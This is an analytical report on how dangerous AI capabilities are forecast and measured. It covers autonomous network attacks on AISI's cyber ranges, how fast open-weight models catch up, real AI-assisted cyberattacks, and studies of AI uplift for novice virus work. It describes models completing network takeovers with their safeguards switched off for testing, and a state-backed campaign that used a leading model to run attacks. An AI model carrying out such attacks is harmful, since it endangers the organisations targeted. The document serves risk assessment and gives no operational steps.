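A company that tests a model before release has to estimate how dangerous the model might become when other people use it. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which the company adds protections before its test results reach the level it considers dangerous. AISI's illustration suggests how large the buffer might need to be. If a company tests with 2 million tokens and attackers can use 50 million, the attackers' success rate might be 25 percentage points higher. A company worried about a 50% success rate would then have to add protections when its own tests showed 25%. This buffer accounts only for larger token budgets, not for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

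Anthropic's original 2023 policy contained a buffer of this kind. According to Davidson and colleagues, it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and it treated a model as reaching the danger threshold if the model passed half of the tasks. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its standard protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

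The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 relies on argument, and its main sections set no numerical allowance for untapped capability. It commits the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also recommends that all leading developers make a strong case that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if somebody steals the models. This approach lets the company consider all the available evidence, but outsiders can't easily tell whether its allowance was large enough.

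One threshold in the policy depends on efficiency. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5" of competitive. A model that could do so at 20 times the competitive cost would not meet this condition. If costs fell by a factor of 5 to 12 a year, as in the price studies, it would meet the condition within seven to ten months. A second condition, a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, applies whatever the cost.

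OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit policy about elicitation. It commits the company to testing with the best available scaffolds, the model's most capable settings, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its tests when necessary. The framework sets no numerical margin either. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

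A case from that August shows how such a policy can work when tests are inconclusive. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that, after a few days of testing Astra, then an upcoming model, the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI could treat the possibility as serious without first showing that Astra definitely had those capabilities.

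Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that testers should put about as much effort into elicitation as a motivated bad actor would. It warns that otherwise someone may discover a new technique after release and reveal that the model lacked sufficient safeguards. But there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance, so the paper finds no clear point at which to stop. It would be safer to put in more effort than any attacker, but the paper considers this probably too conservative and a poor use of resources. It leaves the right amount of effort open.

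The code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires signatories to give regulators a safety framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%, though Anthropic has since replaced the version they scored. Stelling and colleagues argue that danger thresholds should include safety margins, and that companies may need new protections when scaffolds improve, even if the model stays the same.

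A company can make such updates only while it controls the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a company could use a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use a model and blocks dangerous enhancements. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use or block enhancements, so its tests before release have to allow for every improvement anyone might later make. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by saying that testers should fine-tune a model themselves if the company plans to release its weights.

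## Autonomous network attacks, 2024 to 2026

The public record of AI breaking into computer networks without human help is unusually full for a dangerous capability, and runs from crude demonstrations to real attacks. In April 2024, Fang and colleagues' agent could exploit many known flaws one at a time when given a description of each. Taking over a company's network is much harder, because the attacker has to carry out dozens of steps across several machines and recover when a step fails. By the end of 2026, the best models could do this reliably and cheaply in a simulation. Criminals were also using AI against real organisations, but mostly with less capable models and through known weaknesses.

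### The Last Ones

AISI tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that are safe to attack. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per run.

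| Model | Result published | Runs that completed all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not given |

The first two rows come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the third from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. Its averages imply that the seven failed runs stopped after about 18 steps, not much further than Opus 4.6 usually got, so most of its advantage came from the three runs that got past the later obstacles.

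With only ten runs each, the change from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself, because a gap at least that large could appear about a quarter of the time even if both versions had the same true success rate. But the newer version also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. No model had completed it before, so the improvement was probably real. AISI points out that the improvement came from a later version of the same model, not a new release. Forecasts based only on release dates would miss such gains.

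More computation would probably have helped too. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its 100-million-token limit, which is consistent with the earlier experiments on token budgets.

The range was also an easy target because it had no security team or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

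### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, reviewed the design. AISI had arranged weaknesses in "The Last Ones" into a route for the attacker to find, but it planted no route in Zero Energy, so a model had to find one that nobody had designed.

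| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs solved | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost to solve | – | $429 | $168 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the result on 1 December. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That figure made headlines, but the median run cost more than three times as much.

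Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model usually succeeds, but weaker evidence that it almost never fails. A model that failed one time in ten would still succeed in all twelve runs 28% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 74% to 100%.

The test avoids several of the problems that weakened earlier demonstrations. The range was new, so the models could not have memorised a published solution, and AISI had turned off internet access, so they could not look one up. Nobody helped them during the attack. AISI observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

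Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the main limits. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could get the public version to do. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and from a foothold separately in the next version. The mistake matters less for the comparison with "The Last Ones", where models also started inside the network.

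The largest difference between Zero Energy and a real company is that the range had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

Other tests suggest that avoiding detection is the models' weak point. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on short tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. Almost all of the measured progress was therefore in skills that Zero Energy tests, which do not include evading detection.

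Speed may partly make up for this. If a security team had a 10% chance each hour (an invented figure) of noticing and stopping an attack, an attack that needs 42.6 hours would finish only about 1% of the time. One that needs 15.4 hours would finish 20% of the time, and one that needs 5 hours and 18 minutes, 57%. A model that attacks faster without becoming stealthier would still finish its attacks much more often.

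Evaluators also differ over how well defended a target has to be before beating it counts as a critical capability. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, among other things, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true because Zero Energy follows many good security practices but has no active defenders.

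GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every completed run. There was no costly or unreliable first success to serve as a warning, which counts against the expectation that a crude version of each capability will appear first. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

However, GPT-5.6 Sol was close to competent. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it nearly completed "The Last Ones". AISI says it might also have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its true success rate there may have been low rather than zero. The useful warning came in April, when a model finished the easier range in 3 of 10 runs. Seven months later, AISI's tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably solve a harder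 one.

### Cyber time horizons

AISI also tracks progress with a set of narrower tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From these times it calculates each model's 80% time horizon, allowing only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old and new models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

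In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the revised rate, horizons grow nearly sixfold each year instead of nearly threefold.

Going from a 16-minute horizon to an 8-hour one takes about five doublings, or 39 months at the slower of the two estimated rates and 23 months at the faster one. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, an 8-hour horizon would arrive around the end of 2028 or in the late summer of 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was already solving all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt.

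That comparison exaggerates the error somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model of its time. Six tasks are also too few to establish an 80% horizon, and AISI has timed only a few people on them. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI cannot tell how quickly the newest models would become unreliable on longer ones. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

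The 4.7-month estimate is more robust than the horizon estimates. When AISI left out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate data on software tasks give 4.2 months over a similar period. But Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted, and in May AISI could not say whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. By December, according to Thesis9, AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly that year and saw no evidence that progress was slowing.

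### The expensive pen tester

Companies pay penetration testers, or pen testers, to attack their own systems and report the weaknesses. After AISI's April result, Rob Bowley argued in a personal blog post, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, that Mythos Preview was simply an expensive pen tester. He started from the best Opus 4.6 run, which had cost about $80. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, and Bowley expected it to need more tokens for the harder final steps, so he estimated $880 per run. With 3 successes in 10 runs, a complete attack would cost about $2,900 to $3,500. A human expert charging $125 to $190 an hour would take 14 hours and cost $1,750 to $2,625.

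Bowley was right to count the failed runs, which headlines about the first complete attack left out. Bowley also noticed that counting steps makes a partial attack look closer to success than it is. Opus 4.6's best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps account for only about 6 of the 14 hours a human would need for the whole attack.

Two of the figures are doubtful, however. AISI's posts give the human time as 20 hours, not 14, which raises the expert's cost to between $2,500 and $3,800. The estimate of $880 per run also seems too high. AISI limited every run to 100 million tokens, and a run that long with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. Mythos Preview is five times the price, so a run with it should have cost at most about $425, unless it used a much larger share of the more expensive kinds of token.

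| | Cost per run | Runs that succeeded | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowley's estimate | $880 | 3 of 10 | $2,933 |
| The same, with AISI's token limit | $425 | 3 of 10 | $1,417 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, at the same price | $425 | 6 of 10 | $708 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | $168 (median) | 12 of 12 | about $168 |

With those corrections, a complete attack by the model in April probably already cost 40% to 60% less than one by the expert. Even at Bowley's figure of $880 per run, the newer version's success rate would have lowered the cost of a complete attack to $1,467, less than the lowest estimate for a human. By December, a model could solve a harder range for a small fraction of that.

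Bowley had said only that a human was cheaper "today" and made no forecast. The high cost of using a model was therefore no reason to stop worrying. Still, the model's fee is only part of the cost of a real attack. Somebody has to choose the target, get the first foothold if the model cannot, and turn stolen data into money, and none of that became cheaper in AISI's tests.

### What Mythos Preview added

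Other sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities, partly because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and its release had not led to a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about two skills that people often confuse.

The first is developing exploits for known flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had seemed equal in large part because some early comparisons used an older, weaker version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models were already near the maximum score.

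Epoch AI was much less sure about the second skill, finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software with Mythos Preview, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws in a search on that scale. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

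Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in judging which flaws were real and serious. That saves people a great deal of checking. In May 2026, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* suggested that success with these models might depend more on how well people directed them and checked their results than on full autonomy.

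Zero Energy later provided evidence on both points. The Astra models had to find their own route through the network, and did so without human direction. Mythos Preview did not take the test, so the result doesn't settle how good it was at finding flaws. But the limits users encountered in May were a poor guide to what the best models could do by the end of the year.

### Who gets the capability, and when

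Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a capability can spread widely while the leading developers stay ahead. In their model, a developer's performance depends on how much it invests in training compute and how efficiently it uses that compute:

performance = *f*(investment)

Better chips and algorithms raise the efficiency *f* over time, which has two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance takes less investment, so more people can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given investment buys better performance, so the largest investors reach new capabilities first.

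Their example is a program that recognises images with 93% accuracy. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8 times a year. If every developer shares the same gains in efficiency and nobody changes their budget, the delay between two developers is

years = ln(leader's budget / follower's budget) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

At a rate of 3.8x a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is about 21 months behind, and one with a hundredth is about three and a half years behind.

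Open-weight models provide a test, because their developers have generally trailed the leading companies.

| Comparison | Open-weight lag |
| --- | --- |
| AISI's internal tests, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI's cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, GLM-5.3 (October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

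The AISI figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. GLM is a series of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI considers its range results weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has few ranges. The lag seems to have shrunk since 2025, but the October figure is no evidence that it is still shrinking.

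GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks four months after Opus 4.6 came out, which is an example of the access effect. By then, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which is an example of the performance effect. OpenAI's Astra models were then the first to solve Zero Energy. In each case, the first model to succeed came from a company that keeps its weights private.

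The lag is shorter than one might expect from the budgets. At the efficiency gain in Pilz and colleagues' example, the formula predicts a delay of four to seven months for a developer with roughly half the leader's budget. Developers who spend much less must be catching up in some other way. Pilz and colleagues mention leaks, independent discovery of the same methods, and employees who change companies.

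The simple version of the model understates attackers' access to AI capabilities because it assumes that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, someone with no training budget can use the model the same day and pay only to run it. Access therefore jumps each time a better open-weight model appears.

A lag measured in months can also understate a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the recent jumps in ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

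### Cost at equal reliability

Open-weight models also made some attacks much cheaper. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so differences in reliability did not affect the comparison.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 5 months later | $0.28 | 45 |
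| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2, 4 months later | $6.12 | 2.5 |

The two ratios differ so much that quoting only the larger one could mislead readers. A 2.5-fold fall in four months is already faster than most of the general price trends, and a 45-fold fall in five months is far faster. Part of either fall may come from developers' pricing decisions, because AISI used their advertised prices.

The comparison also leaves out every task that the cheaper model sometimes fails. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the leading models on cyber tasks even when it was new. A full run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, but the DeepSeek run got less far. The 45-fold saving would benefit an attacker who needs many simple break-ins, but an attacker who needs a long attack on a single network might spend the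 money and gain nothing.

In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before the fixes reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mythos Preview had built exploits from Firefox patches earlier in the year. The two tests differed, so they can't be used to measure the lag between the models precisely, but a similar ability had reached an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

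How much this matters depends on the target. Pilz and colleagues note that a leader's advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling, because followers can eventually reach it too. Attacking an old, unpatched network has such a ceiling, since a better model can do no more than take it over completely. A model several months behind may not be enough against defenders who also use the best models.

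### Harm so far

Real attacks have changed less than test results have. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

The number of software flaws fixed and the number of attacks need not rise together. If a software maker finds and fixes a flaw first, it may never help an attacker. Attackers can also use a single old flaw against thousands of companies that have not installed the fix.

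At the start of November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. He warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Experts still had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

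Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combine ready-made scaffolds, built for authorised security tests, with cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. The rise is compatible with the earlier statements, because attacks that use AI can increase a great deal before they noticeably raise the total.

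These attacks look very different from Zero Energy. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that ordinary security practices would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Defenders could also easily detect the tools, though the agency warned that future tools might be harder to detect. These findings support Bowley's other argument, that the greatest danger to most organisations comes from familiar weaknesses rather than sophisticated attacks. They also fit the access effect, since much of the harm seems to come from cheap models that are good enough to search continuously for other people's mistakes, rather than from the most capable models.

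The closest early demonstration was the 2024 agent that exploited known flaws. That paper came about 29 months before the rise that the NCSC dates from September 2026. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* discusses an earlier campaign by a group with more resources, which Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored. The group used a leading model to run most of its attacks on about 30 organisations. Anthropic made the campaign public in November 2025, about 19 months after the 2024 paper, when open-weight models were further behind. Irregular calls it the first publicly documented case of its kind. These are only two cases, but their order is what one would expect if a government can use a capability while it is still expensive and criminals have to wait until it is cheap.

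Defenders have some time to prepare, because the leading companies usually find a capability months before it appears in an open-weight model. OpenAI, for example, gives only approved security users access to the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions on cyber work. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their best models to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and the surge in recorded flaws is a sign that this is happening. But users aren't protected from a flaw until they install the fix. Dave Chismon of the NCSC also argues that defenders cannot yet let AI act as freely as attackers can, which gives attackers an advantage at least in the short term.

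On the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which said that the progress of the leading models changes the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. Many organisations take much longer to install fixes, but Epoch AI's Firefox study suggests that even hours may sometimes be too slow.

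OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar abilities would appear between March and June 2027, and OpenAI's safeguards would not apply to it.

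## When the demonstration covers only part of the task: biology

A network attack takes place entirely on computers, so a test can include nearly all of it. A person who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, laboratory skill and some luck. A demonstration that AI can do the planning or design may therefore reveal little about whether that person would succeed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a project has five steps. Four of them each cost $10,000 and work 80% of the time. The fifth costs $160,000 and works 5% of the time. Failures show up only at the end, so every attempt means paying for all five steps.

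| What AI changes | Cost per attempt | Chance that all five steps work | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $200,000 | 2.0% | $9.8 million |
| One easy step becomes free and certain | $190,000 | 2.6% | $7.4 million |
| All four easy steps become free and certain | $160,000 | 5.0% | $3.2 million |
| The hard step costs half as much and works 20% of the time | $120,000 | 8.2% | $1.5 million |

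Making one easy step free lowers the cost of an attempt by only 5%. Even with perfect help on all four easy steps, 19 in 20 attempts still fail. Modestly improving the hard step helps more than perfecting all the others, so a forecaster needs to know which step is hard and whether software can help with it.

Help with the easy steps can still be dangerous if it leads more people to try. If ten times as many people try, each with the same chance of success as before, about ten times as many will succeed.

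### Designs and working viruses

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described reversing the goal of an AI program for discovering drugs. The program normally avoids molecules that it predicts will be toxic, but they had it seek them out. It proposed 40,000 such molecules in six hours. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) still used that figure to introduce the danger of AI-designed weapons.

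The researchers did not make any of the 40,000 molecules, so a chemist would still have to find out which of them could exist, how to make them and whether they were as toxic as the program predicted. Governments made effective chemical weapons long before AI, so a shortage of designs was probably never the main obstacle, and a list of new designs is little help to someone who can't make the existing weapons.

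In 2025, Samuel King, Claudia Driscoll and colleagues went further and built what their AI models had designed. The models wrote complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 (about 5%) produced working viruses. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange said that the most unusual one differed by about 7% from anything seen in nature, and that the new viruses worked better than the best natural ones. The second claim is too broad, because the team compared the new viruses mainly with the one natural virus that had served as a template.

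A 5% success rate was good enough because the team could quickly and safely test every design on bacteria. Nobody can screen hundreds of designs for a human virus by infecting people, so checking which ones work, which takes little effort for a break-in, would be a serious obstacle. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that then worked in experiments. It also warned that the barriers to turning a design into a physical organism are falling.

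Scientists had made viruses from their genetic sequences long before these models existed. An American team announced in 2002 that it had made poliovirus this way, and in 2017 news emerged that a Canadian team had done the same with horsepox, a much larger virus related to smallpox. Both teams were specialists with established laboratories. No publicly known attack has used a synthesised virus in the 24 years since the first announcement, during which reading DNA became thousands of times cheaper.

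That record is evidence against the idea that a laboratory demonstration soon leads to misuse. It is weaker evidence about the future, because few people have wanted to carry out such an attack, and those without training had no expert to ask. AI might give untrained people that expert help.

### Novices on paper and in the laboratory

Researchers call the improvement in people's performance when they use AI "uplift". On written tasks the uplift is large. The AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are different from probability. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would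 mean that 34% of the AI group did, which is 3.4 times the rate. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, it would mean 82% of the AI group did.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also found a large effect. Novices answered biology questions about four times as accurately with AI as without it. They still did worse than the models alone, so some of the models' knowledge was lost in the conversation.

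The best evidence about laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

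The five tasks together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small amounts of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. The main result was the share who completed the middle three tasks. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict that share (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

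| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median forecast for the three core tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Kept cells alive to the required standard | 55.3% | 68.8% |

AI did not help more people finish, but only nine people finished, too few to conclude that AI was useless. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the completion rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The team calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

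Other results point to a small benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks in one analysis, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

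The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than combining them into one project. But someone with more practice at using AI might have got more help from the models. Four in ten participants in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

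### Missing skill or bad advice

Many readers took the result as proof that laboratory skill can't be learned from a chatbot. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation by reading participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models from the DNA task, in which participants had to work out a plan on a computer before they touched any equipment.

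The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but only 29 of them had a plan that could have worked. Many had requested several materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implied. The lower figure had made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

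If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three tasks. Still, much of the apparent lack of skill was due to bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes.

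A new laboratory trial would show whether that matters, but the newer results so far come from planning exercises and simulations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra included simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms.

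Models can clearly help when skilled people do the physical work. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a routine laboratory procedure over several rounds, with real experiments after each round. This suggests AI may help trained biologists sooner than it helps novices. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but they can already do the physical work, which novices find hardest.

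### What the experts expected

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

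The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, written with the help of 57 virologists, as AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* explains. Most survey participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey. On questions in their own specialties, o3 beat 94% of the virologists, according to METR (2026).

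Forecasters expected AI to reach its test score at least five years later than it did, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory that summer. Virologists overestimated the novices most, predicting that 40% of the AI group would finish, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

The rise to 1.5% depended on a high test score translating into real help, which the trial makes doubtful, at least for novices using 2025 models. The conditional forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. That is slightly below 1.5%, even though half of non-experts actually making a virus is much more dangerous than a model doing well on multiple-choice questions. These forecasts are better read as a sign that experts take the danger seriously than as measurements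 of it.

After learning the trial's results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of an AI group to finish in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. But they made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from bad advice. If newer models no longer give bad advice, 7% may be too low.

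### Whether skill is still the barrier

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that people have overestimated each new technology in this field since the 1980s. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she attributes this to neglect of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people can't fully put into words. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not realise they have it, and some exists only in teams that have worked together.

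Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. The scientists who designed it sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce the weapon. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took a further three years. If trained staff with complete instructions needed that much help, she argues, AI-written instructions will not be enough for a novice, who can't tell when the instructions are wrong. She adds that a pathogen is not yet a weapon, and that each later stage requires different skills. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* makes a similar point about improvised laboratories, where a beginner's experiments may fail for weeks for reasons the beginner doesn't understand.

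Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" combines skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They think the easier skills are enough for some kinds of misuse. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can acquire some tacit skills alone, although making explosives differs from working with living organisms.

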